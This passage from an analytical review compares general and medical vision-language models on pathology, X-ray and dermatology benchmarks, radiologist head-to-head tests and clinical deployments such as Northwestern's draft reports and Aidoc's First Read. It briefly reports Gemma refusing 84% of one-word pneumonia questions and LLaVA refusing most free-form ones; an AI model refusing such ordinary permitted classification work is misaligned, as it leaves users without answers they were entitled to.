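The Camelyon17 gain can't be credited to in-context learning alone, because the encoder had already learned the task from labelled images. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small CLIP model on the source images with a similar loss and had it classify the test images directly, without Gemini. On Camelyon17, it beat zero-shot Gemini by 32.4 points and came within two points of Gemini given seven examples. It also beat zero-shot Gemini by 12.3 points on HAM10000, but did worse than Gemini on the other two datasets.

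Gemini may have contributed little to the result with seven examples. An encoder that has learned to group tumour patches together will tend to retrieve seven tumour patches for a new one, and the prompt then lists "tumor" seven times. A model could score well by repeating the most common label without comparing any images. Copying is a plausible explanation with seven examples, but it can't explain the result with one, because Gemini's accuracy would then have been much closer to the small classifier's. An easy check would be to count how often Gemini's answer differed from the majority label, and how often it was right when it did.

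Later work supports the finding that poor examples harm performance. For *SMMILE* (2025), eleven medical experts wrote 111 problems, each with examples chosen to teach the task. Most of the 15 models tested were moderate to poor at learning from these examples, and a single irrelevant one could reduce performance by up to 9.5%. *MedICL* (2026) selects examples by type of scan, part of the body and type of question, then checks whether the model can answer them. This filter is sensible, but the model may learn less from examples it can already answer.

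### Fine-tuning general and medical models

If a hospital has enough labelled images to train a selector, it can also fine-tune a model for the task. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, asked whether it matters if that model is general or medical. They compared two general models with three medical relatives of CLIP, before and after LoRA. These are some of the AUCs:

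| Model | Camelyon17 | CheXpert X-rays | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (general) | 53.0% → 99.9% | 54.1% → 85.7% | 72.1% → 89.2% |
| BLIP2 (general) | 51.8% → 99.9% | 63.7% → 86.6% | 44.4% → 89.2% |
| MedCLIP (radiology) | 76.4% → 97.6% | 48.3% → 90.4% | 54.1% → 86.4% |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical figures) | 75.9% → 99.0% | 72.5% → 84.6% | 67.3% → 88.6% |
| PLIP (pathology) | 74.5% → 99.9% | 52.9% → 52.9% | 57.7% → 86.9% |

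The medical models started more than 20 points ahead on Camelyon17, and fine-tuning erased the lead. Zhong and colleagues conclude that adapting a general model can be a cheaper alternative to building a medical one. Their most striking result is that fine-tuned general models beat the medical ones in every case, but the medical models in that comparison had not been fine-tuned. When both kinds were fine-tuned with LoRA, MedCLIP still led by about four points on chest X-rays. PLIP's identical scores on CheXpert suggest that its training run failed, so that comparison is best ignored.

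The pattern was similar on question answering. LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, outscored the original by almost 10 points on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions before fine-tuning and by 7.6 points after fine-tuning with LoRA. On SLAKE and PathVQA, the two models ended up within a point of each other.

These results are good evidence that a general model can learn a medical task with few resources, but much weaker evidence of how well it would perform at a new hospital. This is because Zhong and colleagues use "out-of-domain" to mean a type of image that the medical model never trained on, such as retinal scans for a model trained on X-rays.

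A model with broad medical training can still need fine-tuning. MedGemma was trained on more than 32 million tissue patches, but according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, it scored only 32.8% on a new collection of bowel-tissue patches. Fine-tuning on that collection raised the score to 94.5%.

### MedGemma against its base model

The best evidence for continued medical training comes from MedGemma's developers, who compared it with the Gemma model of the same size. Google updated the model in 2026, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the tests with newer general models:

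| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert X-rays, F1 | 32.6% | 48.1% | 48.2% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| NIH X-rays, F1 | 32.0% | 50.1% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 46.9% |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 52.5% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Tissue patches, accuracy | 37.1% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 42.7% | 59.1% |
| Retinal photographs, accuracy | 14.4% | 64.9% | 76.8% | 27.7% | 63.4% |

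The first two rows are the most relevant to a change of hospital. MIMIC-CXR was the only dedicated chest X-ray collection used to train the first MedGemma, and the developers list the CheXpert and NIH collections as unseen. The training data may still have included a few NIH images through SLAKE, which reuses some of them. MedGemma's gains over Gemma were 15.5 and 18.1 points on these outside collections, at least as large as its 13.8-point gain on MIMIC-CXR images with a similar style of label. If MedGemma had only learned features specific to one hospital, it should have gained less elsewhere.

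There are reasons for caution. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, so it can rise because a model has learned when to answer "yes" as well as because it reads X-rays better. A model that calls a finding present in every image has

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of images with the finding. That is 33% when p is 20%, so an F1 of 32.6% could reflect very little skill. The developers also tuned the prompts for MedGemma by hand. The other three rows use Google's own test sets, which probably resemble MedGemma's training data more than the outside X-rays do. And Gemma's 14.4% on a five-option retinal test is worse than guessing, so some of MedGemma's 50-point lead may come from learning the grading scale.

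The newer results complicate the case for medical training. MedGemma 1.5 trained on another 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, but its scores on the two outside collections barely changed or fell slightly. This may be because Google kept the image encoder frozen. Gemini's score on CheXpert rose by 14.2 points in one generation, almost as much as medical training had added to Gemma. Gemini 3 Pro now scores higher than MedGemma 1.5 on CheXpert and skin photographs, but lower on the other three tests. Gemini 3 Pro is presumably far larger, so medical training remains attractive for a small model that a hospital can run itself.

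### Tests by other groups

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared Gemma with MedGemma and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. The models had to identify brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on X-rays, melanoma in skin images and cancer in breast tissue. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images and six versions of the question. The researchers asked each version with and without an instruction to answer in one word. The table gives averages over all four tasks:

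| Model | One word: right / wrong / refused | Right, if answered | Free reply: right / wrong / refused | Right, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45% / 34% / 22% | 57% | 45% / 35% / 20% | 56% |
| MedGemma | 68% / 32% / 1% | 68% | 36% / 27% / 38% | 57% |
| LLaVA | 58% / 42% / 0% | 58% | 17% / 11% / 72% | 61% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% / 48% / 0% | 52% | 47% / 42% / 11% | 53% |

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training gives no consistent advantage, which is a fair summary of the two pairs of models. MedGemma was 11 points more accurate than Gemma on the questions each answered in one word, but this lead nearly disappeared when they could reply freely. LLaVA-Med did worse than its base model in both formats.

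On pneumonia, tested with CheXpert images, MedGemma answered about 70% of one-word questions correctly and Gemma about 60%, excluding refusals. This agrees with the developers' finding on the same dataset. On breast tissue, MedGemma's accuracy was close to chance, which is hard to reconcile with its strong score on Google's internal tissue test.

The wording of the question mattered as much as medical training. Listing "No Pneumonia" before "Pneumonia" raised MedGemma's accuracy from 56% to 75%. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% on all six versions of the pneumonia question, with F1 scores of either 0% or 67%. A model that gives the same answer for every image would get these scores, since half the images are positive. Its F1 would be 0% if it always answered "No Pneumonia" and 2p/(1 + p), or 67%, if it always answered "Pneumonia", where p is the share of positive images.

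The researchers had each model describe the image, then asked GPT-5.1 for a diagnosis based on the description alone. Gemma's F1 on skin cancer rose by 23 points to 65%, but the same baseline of calling every image cancer would have scored 67%. This undercuts the researchers' interpretation of the gain as a sign that the descriptions contained partly useful information.

Larger comparisons also find that the benefit of medical training depends on how developers do it. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) reports scores of 34.3% for Gemma 3 4B, 34.4% for MedGemma 4B and 44.4% for MedGemma 1.5 on Korean licensing-exam questions with images. MedGemma was no better than Gemma at 27 billion parameters. The best medical model scored 66.1% and the best general one 83.7%. *MMBU* (2026) compares six pairs of medical and general models across eight biomedical fields. MedGemma and OctoMed did better than their general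 counterparts in several fields, while Lingshu-32B did worse in most.

### What medical training does to the image encoder

Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, tested image encoders separately from the language models. They trained probes on each encoder's embeddings of eight medical datasets. They saw no clear advantage from medical training and argue that a better text encoder matters more. Their accuracy figures are less uniform than that conclusion suggests:

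| Dataset | LLaVA → LLaVA-Med | SigLIP → MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 92% → 93% | 95% → 97% |
| COVID-19 CT | 93% → 95% | 90% → 95% |
| Chest X-ray | 96% → 96% | 95% → 98% |
| Breast ultrasound | 78% → 82% | 78% → 82% |
| Breast tissue | 86% → 86% | 85% → 87% |
| Cervical cells | 56% → 54% | 59% → 64% |
| Retinal photographs | 57% → 57% | 53% → 66% |
| Skin | 74% → 73% | 76% → 77% |

MedSigLIP, MedGemma's image encoder, beat SigLIP on all eight datasets, though often by a margin that could be noise. The largest gain was on retinal photographs, of which MedGemma's training data contained about 199,000. LLaVA-Med performed about as well as LLaVA except on breast ultrasound. LLM2CLIP, a general model trained with the help of a large language model, provides the strongest support for the text-encoder argument. It came within three points of MedSigLIP on six datasets, but was four points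 behind on cervical cells and seven behind on retinal photographs.

The test images came from the same collections as the probes' training images, so these figures don't show which encoder would perform better at a new hospital. *MedProb* (2026) examined the internal representations of complete vision-language models and likewise found that medical adaptation does not consistently make it easier for a linear classifier to extract the information needed for an answer.

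### Building robustness into the training

Most of these models learned from medical data without any specific pressure to ignore hospital differences. Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026), in *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, tried to add that pressure during pretraining. Their model learns to restore hidden parts of images and captions after the program has added noise, changed the contrast or cut sentences. A further loss brings together the embeddings Zᵢ and Zⱼ of clinically similar cases from different sources:

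L_dom = ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖²

On VQA-RAD, the model's accuracy fell 4.4 points, from 83.3% on familiar data to 78.9% across domains. The best earlier method in the comparison fell 8.1 points from almost the same starting accuracy.

The idea is promising, but this result is weak evidence for it. The comparison methods are old, and the tests use question-answering collections, so they don't isolate the effect of changing hospitals. In another table, the same model scores 80.4% on the standard VQA-RAD test. Filvantorkaman and Piri also trained their model from scratch on figures from medical publications, so the result doesn't show that the same losses would make an adapted general model more robust.

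### Faults passed on from a shared base

Products adapted from the same base model could all share its faults. Google encourages such reuse, and Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, describe the company's medical models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt. According to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, the licence requires approval as a medical device before anyone uses the model for direct diagnosis or treatment, and Google accepts no liability.

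Shared faults would weaken the use of one product to check another. Suppose two products each miss 10% of cancers, and their misses have correlation r. The chance that both miss the same cancer is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two products each get 10% of cases wrong, they both get the same case wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when they fail on exactly the same cases.

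The danger still rests mostly on argument, because the paired studies compare a base model with one medical version, and none measures how often several products built on one base make the same mistakes. There is some evidence for the mechanism. MedGemma 1.5 uses the first version's image encoder unchanged, so the language model can still use any hospital signal in those embeddings. Takeda and Sakai found that both general and medical encoders grouped breast ultrasound images by the words written on them, such as "BREAST" and "AXILLA", and that a classifier used those words. Their summary describes general models as particularly vulnerable to this, but their results section reports no significant difference between the two types. Two encoders can learn this weakness separately, so finding it in both does not prove that the medical encoders inherited it.

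Adaptation can also change a base model's behaviour. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked for a one-word answer on whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, Gemma refused 84% of the time and MedGemma 1%. Developers therefore can't assume that a base model's faults or safeguards will survive adaptation.

Undisclosed training data make a model's faults harder to anticipate. Even MedGemma's developers, who publish more than most, do not fully disclose theirs. The *MedGemma Technical Report* says that the volume of Gemma's original training data makes it difficult to tell which general benchmarks were new to the model. Many of the medical datasets are internal. The newer report, on MedGemma 1.5, describes the source of some CT and MRI scans only as a network of outpatient centres in the United States. A clinic in that network could test the model on its own patients and believe it had validated it externally,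 without knowing that the model had trained on scans from the same clinic. It is not known whether this has happened.

### When the model changes after validation

A new version of a model can do worse on a task that the old version has already been tested on. Most scores rose from MedGemma 4B to MedGemma 1.5 4B, but the score on SLAKE fell from 72.3% to 59.8%, and accuracy on PubMedQA, a text-only test, fell from 73.4% to 67.6%. The developers call the losses on SLAKE and VQA-RAD minor and suggest that fine-tuning can make up for them.

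Some of the drop in the SLAKE score may come from answer style, because the score counts words shared with a reference answer. Google also changed its prompts between the two evaluations, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that such changes sometimes had a significant effect. After an update, a hospital would likewise know that performance had changed, but might not know whether the model or the prompt was responsible.

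An open model has an advantage because a hospital can keep the version it tested. The first MedGemma report recommends MedGemma over Gemini to users who need "a frozen model for documentation and reliability". Freezing the weights isn't always enough, though. Takeda and Sakai found that the public copy of LLaVA-Med no longer loaded in a newer version of a standard software library. Running the old library would solve that, but the hospital would have to maintain it, and security updates would become harder to apply.

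### Whether fine-tuning costs robustness

Robustness tests on a general model may not apply after it is fine-tuned. The clearest evidence that adaptation can reduce robustness still comes from ordinary pictures, where fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet but slightly lowered it on shifted images. In medicine, Cui and colleagues found that image damage reduced performance more after LoRA, but weaker learning of the task could explain this. Zhou and colleagues' small CLIP model is a partial counterexample, since it was trained on images from some Camelyon17 hospitals and still scored about 87% on images from others.

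The effect of fine-tuning probably depends heavily on what it rewards. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) examines versions of MedGemma fine-tuned with LoRA to give the same yes/no answer when a question about an X-ray is reworded. The training loss penalises disagreement between the two wordings but not wrong diagnoses, so a model could achieve a low loss by giving a fixed answer to each question, whatever the X-ray shows. The study therefore also runs each model without the image, to detect consistency that comes from ignoring the X-ray.

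## Comparisons with radiologists on hard and atypical cases

A medical model can beat its base model and still read scans less well than a doctor, so measuring that gap requires radiologists who read the same images. The most recent large comparison, from July 2026, is the second version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

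The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. The test has 200 cases, and a model must rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Full points therefore come to 10 per case, and a reader who always answered at full confidence and was right a share a of the time would score

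score = 2,000 × (2a − 1)

Such a reader would need an accuracy of about 75% to match the radiologists and 69% to match Claude Fable 5. A cautious reader could also match the radiologists by getting 99 cases right and answering "I don't know" to the other 101. The radiologists therefore lead on a combined measure of accuracy and caution.

Under these rules, answering at full confidence raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Fifty such answers, each with a 30% chance of being right, would lose 200 points on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but Claude Fable 5 scored higher. Open-weight models and models built for medicine did much worse because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The equal reward and penalty are a choice, and if a confident mistake does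 more harm than a correct answer does good, as with a missed cancer, a fair score would penalise these models even more.

### The first fifty cases

Ten months earlier, the gap in raw accuracy had been very large. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists and trainees at several institutions to submit cases for the first version of the test. Two board-certified radiologists chose 50 single images, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach without laboratory results or other scans. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets, and the lab keeps the cases private.

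Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read all 50 cases. Five chatbots each read every case three times through their public websites, with reasoning modes on. The prompt asked the chatbots for the single most specific diagnosis, with no explanation or expression of doubt. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

| Reader | All 50 cases (95% interval) | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
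|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% (75–90%) | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% (39–52%) | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% (20–42%) | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% (19–39%) | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| o3 | 23% (14–33%) | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% (6–19%) | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% (0–3%) | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The 53-point gap between the radiologists and GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance, and radiologists led by a wide margin on every type of scan. The differences between scan types are much less certain. GPT-5's 45% on MRI comes from 13 images and has an interval of 25% to 67%, so MRI may not be its strongest area.

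Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort barely improved its score. When Datta and colleagues ran the model through its API, it scored 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high effort, while the average time per case rose from about 10 to 66 seconds.

They also rated Claude Opus 4.1's reproducibility as poor because the agreement between its three runs was close to zero on a standard statistic. That statistic is nearly useless here because a model that scores 1% gets zero on almost every case in every run, leaving hardly any variation to measure.

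### How GPT-5 went wrong

Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and sorted the errors into types, with examples from GPT-5:

| Category | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Missing a visible finding | Overlooked the ballooned end of a ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder |
| Perception | Reporting something absent | Described many cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
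| Perception | Wrong location | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Interpretation | Wrong meaning | Noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Interpretation | Stopping too early | Diagnosed a brainstem disease from one feature and missed Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation |
| Communication | Conclusion contradicts findings | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

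They also list four biases that may contribute: holding on to a first guess, favouring common diagnoses, neglecting part of the image, and following the wording of the prompt. In one example of the last bias, GPT-5 spotted both of the abnormal connections between bones in a patient's foot but named only one, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis, so the error is partly due to the test's design.

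The classification helps describe mistakes, but Datta and colleagues give no counts, so readers can't tell from it which type is most common. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what produced its answer, as the tests without images showed.

### Did Gemini 3 Pro overtake the trainees?

In November 2025 the lab reran the same 50 cases with Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 51% through Google's web interface and an average of 57% across three runs through the API (59%, 52% and 60%). Less than four months earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 29%, so the improvement is large and probably real.

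The claim in the title is shakier. With 50 cases, the interval around 57% runs from roughly 43% to 71%, which includes the trainees' 45%. The 45% itself is also doubtful, because the trainees scored above 50% on all three types of scan. Weighting those scores by the number of images gives

(24 × 57% + 13 × 58% + 13 × 53%) / 50 = 56%

The published scores by body system give about 55% for the trainees. The same calculation reproduces the models' overall scores, so the error seems to be in the trainees' figures. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro matched the trainees rather than overtaking them. The radiologists were still about 26 points ahead.

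### Exams with a written case and answer options

The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, outscored radiologists on a Japanese exam. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested models on 94 image-based questions from the 2025 exam. Gemini 3 Pro answered 88% correctly, while five radiologists who had just passed scored between 65% and 83%, averaging 72%.

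The exam differs from RadLE in that it supplies question text, often with clinical details, and a list of possible answers. Miki and colleagues measured how much this helped by removing the images, and by replacing them with images from other questions:

| Model | Correct image | No image | Image from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 78% | 73% |
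| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 81% | 76% |

All three models beat the radiologists' average without seeing an image, much like the text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72 of the 94 questions correctly without images and 83 with them. The 11 extra answers make up most of its lead of about 15 over the radiologists' average. But its higher total doesn't show that it reads scans better than the radiologists do, because it answered most of the questions correctly without seeing a scan. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the exam took place in August 2025, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro's stated knowledge cutoff, and the questions are not public.

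The radiologists' scores are approximate. Three months after the exam, the radiologists reconstructed their answers from memory and notes, and reworked any they had forgotten. Forgetting could have lowered their scores, or later study could have raised them.

Miki and colleagues also counted errors, which complements RadLE's examples. Two raters gave low marks to 109 of the four tested models' image descriptions. The main fault was an invented lesion in 43% of these and a missed lesion in 20%. Gemini 3 Pro produced only 13 of the 109.

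Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* that their company's radiology model was the only one they tested to reach the pass mark on a simulated British specialist exam. Because this is a developer's test of its own product, it deserves less weight than an outside evaluation of the previous version, which they also cite. In that evaluation, organised by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, the model's reports were clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings and the radiologists' reports in 79.6%. Since the radiologists' reports also fell short in about a fifth of ratings, a model could match radiologists and still make errors.

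Radiologists also outperform open models on more ordinary findings. Lotfinia and colleagues gave two radiologists 200 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, with the finding present in half of the cases. Both were more accurate than all the systems tested, which scored between 50% and 73%. But the radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the questions, and the study tested none of the leading closed models.

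### Tests with rare anatomy

RadLE mixes rare diseases with difficult images of common ones, so it can't isolate the effect of rarity. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate it with questions that need almost no medical knowledge, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the heart points to. Its test, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, across seven imaging types. Each of the 34 questions applies to both kinds of image, and the correct answer for the unusual anatomy always differs from the textbook one. The researchers removed markings that would have given the answer away.

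Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience fell only from 91% to 83%, so harder images can explain little of the models' loss. These are some of the results:

| | Typical | Unusual | Average of the two | Textbook answer on unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 87% | 12% |
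| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 62% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 61% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 51% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 40% | 41% |
| Always the textbook answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last row shows a hypothetical program that ignores the image. The average of all 25 models, about 50%, is no better. The models do get some information from the images, since they are sometimes right about unusual anatomy and the program never would be, but they strongly favour common anatomy. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, models answered "two" in 96% of cases.

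MedGemma, the medically trained version of Gemma, scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy but 4 points lower on unusual anatomy. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the worry that training on more medical images mainly teaches a model what patients usually look like.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Larger models.** Between the 2-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on unusual anatomy rose only from 25.0% to 25.9%.
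- **A warning in the prompt.** Telling eight models that the image might show rare anatomy improved seven of them by 4 to 14 points and made the eighth 6 points worse.
- **More reasoning.** Changing the reasoning budget moved accuracy on unusual anatomy by 1 to 4 points in three leading models, with no consistent gain.
- **Permission to be unsure.** Leading models chose "Unsure" for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

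The warning helps less than its gains suggest. When the researchers falsely told models to expect unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on typical images, so the warning had changed their guesses without improving their ability to read the images. When asked whether anything looked atypical, models also flagged most of the typical images and most of the unusual ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at this task, mentioned the real abnormality in 34.1% of the unusual images it flagged.

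This test is close to an extreme prevalence shift. Horseshoe kidney, one form of fused kidney, affects about one person in 500, so a program that always answered "two kidneys" would be right about 99.8% of the time in a general population, and ordinary accuracy would not reveal the fault. Mayer and colleagues showed that the fault exists, but they did not measure diagnosis in practice, so their test does not show how often it harms patients. Their images are also public, so training-data contamination may have raised the scores. Gemini's progress on RadLE is a reason not to assume that 2026 models do as badly.

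### Which way the limitations bias the results

Small samples make a result imprecise but don't bias it. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±14 points with 50 cases and ±7 with 200. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven systems on 32 difficult patient cases, the best system solved eight cases and the worst solved five, a difference well within chance. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) has 679 radiology cases and 23 emergency cases, and the interval around GPT-5's score is almost five times as wide for the emergency cases.

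RadLE's first version had only four radiologists, and a different four could have scored noticeably higher or lower. The trainees' interval of 39–52% is probably too narrow, because it is about what 200 independent readings would give, and these readings came from four people reading the same 50 cases.

Testing on hard cases inflates error rates for both radiologists and models. GPT-5's 30% accuracy on RadLE doesn't mean that it would misread 70% of the scans in an ordinary clinic, and estimating its error rate there requires studies of routine reading. But every RadLE image has a diagnosis to find, so RadLE scores would be too high for a model that often reports disease in healthy patients.

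RadLE's selection rules probably favour the radiologists. Both selectors had seen each kind of case in the previous five years, and the diagnosis had to be clear from the image. Cases that confuse most radiologists but that a model might solve were therefore unlikely to be included. Some of the human lead comes from choosing cases that radiologists know how to solve, although this can't plausibly explain the whole 53-point lead in the first version.

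Models and radiologists both score lower when they work from one image without a clinical history. In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, a brief history made all three chatbots more accurate on 138 single-image cases. It isn't clear whether a history would help the models or the radiologists more. The Japanese exam suggests that written information could bring the models' scores close to or above the radiologists', even if the models still read images less well.

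Radiologists also normally scroll through a whole scan and compare it with earlier ones, which RadLE did not allow. Models may benefit less from being able to do this. In *ABRA* (2026), models operate an image viewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all annotation tasks when it was given the correct finding in advance, but in only 2% when it had to find the abnormality itself. GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 90% to 25%. The models could use the viewer but usually could not find the abnormality, so tests with one preselected image may understate the radiologists' lead.

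## Studies in clinical use and the evidence regulators require

In the comparisons with radiologists, the models mostly read images without a doctor's involvement. A hospital is more likely to give a model's output to a doctor, who can correct it or be misled by it. Studies in clinical use therefore need to measure how well doctors perform with the model, and ideally what happens to their patients.

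The most informative studies are prospective, meaning researchers plan them before collecting the cases. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that vision-language models' impressive results generally come from retrospective studies, often small ones, and that performance may fall in prospective or multicentre trials. The prospective studies described here all tested models built for medicine, so they are not evidence about general chatbots.

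### Draft X-ray reports at Northwestern

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a vision-language model during about five months of routine use at Northwestern's 12-hospital system in Illinois. They had trained the model on the system's own X-rays and reports. It is small by current standards, with an 86-million-parameter image encoder and a 125-million-parameter language model. It drafts a report within seconds from the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison and the reason for the exam, and a radiologist then edits the draft.

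The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists read with a draft from the model with 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they started using it. The average time to write a report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. The true reduction could be from about 8 to 51 seconds, a wide range because fewer than 30 radiologists took part. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no similar change over the period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have used the drafts more often on easier images.

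Accuracy did not change measurably. Other radiologists reviewed 400 reports from each group without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in quality or in the types of error. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 assisted reports and 16 of the unassisted ones. These results are evidence against large harms, but the review could have missed small ones. If about 3% to 4% of reports contain an important error, the measured difference between two groups of 400 is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way.

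Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could identify urgent cases of pneumothorax, or air around the lung. They ran the test on 97,651 X-rays without showing anyone the alerts. The system flagged 78 X-rays, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. According to the final reports, 33 X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax that needed a call to the patient's doctors. The system had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 73% (95% interval roughly 56% to 85%). Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

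The alerts were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the medical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but a silent test can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

The model was used in the same health system that supplied its training data, so the study is not an external validation. The twelve hospitals provide some variety, but the study doesn't show how the drafts would perform elsewhere.

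### Aidoc's evaluation of First Read

A more recent evaluation found a gain in accuracy with First Read, a product from the medical AI company Aidoc that drafts full radiology reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc released the results on 30 November 2026, and Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Independent specialist radiologists reviewed the reports on more than 20,000 scans without knowing which readers had used First Read.

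| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc reports that First Read was associated with 45% fewer important discrepancies in CT reports and 31% fewer in X-ray reports. That is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. These reductions would be valuable, but they are small enough that the Northwestern review could have missed them.

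The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out differences between the two groups. If better radiologists used First Read, or used it on easier scans, their reports would contain fewer errors even if the drafts had no effect. Random assignment would be the best protection against this. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and because the company sells the product, a repeat by an outside group would be stronger evidence. In the announcement, "peer-review study" means that radiologists checked each other's reports, not that a journal reviewed a paper.

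Aidoc's First Read is still investigational. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a breakthrough designation for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but doesn't permit sale. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that Aidoc wants the product to draft text on more than 100 findings. Average accuracy over all reports could improve while accuracy on a rare finding got worse, so the evidence needs to cover each finding separately. Such a fault could spread widely, since Aidoc (2026) says nearly 2,000 hospitals use its products.

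### A randomised trial in eye care

*An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested EyeFM in a randomized trial. According to Ohio State University's *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, EyeFM combines a language model with an image model trained on 14.5 million retinal images of five types. The Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger reports that the trial had 668 participants.

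Eye doctors who used EyeFM diagnosed 92.2% of patients correctly, compared with 75.4% for those who didn't. They also wrote their reports about 63 seconds faster. AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*, a summary of a review of the field, calls these results the strongest clinical evidence for any of the eye models it covers.

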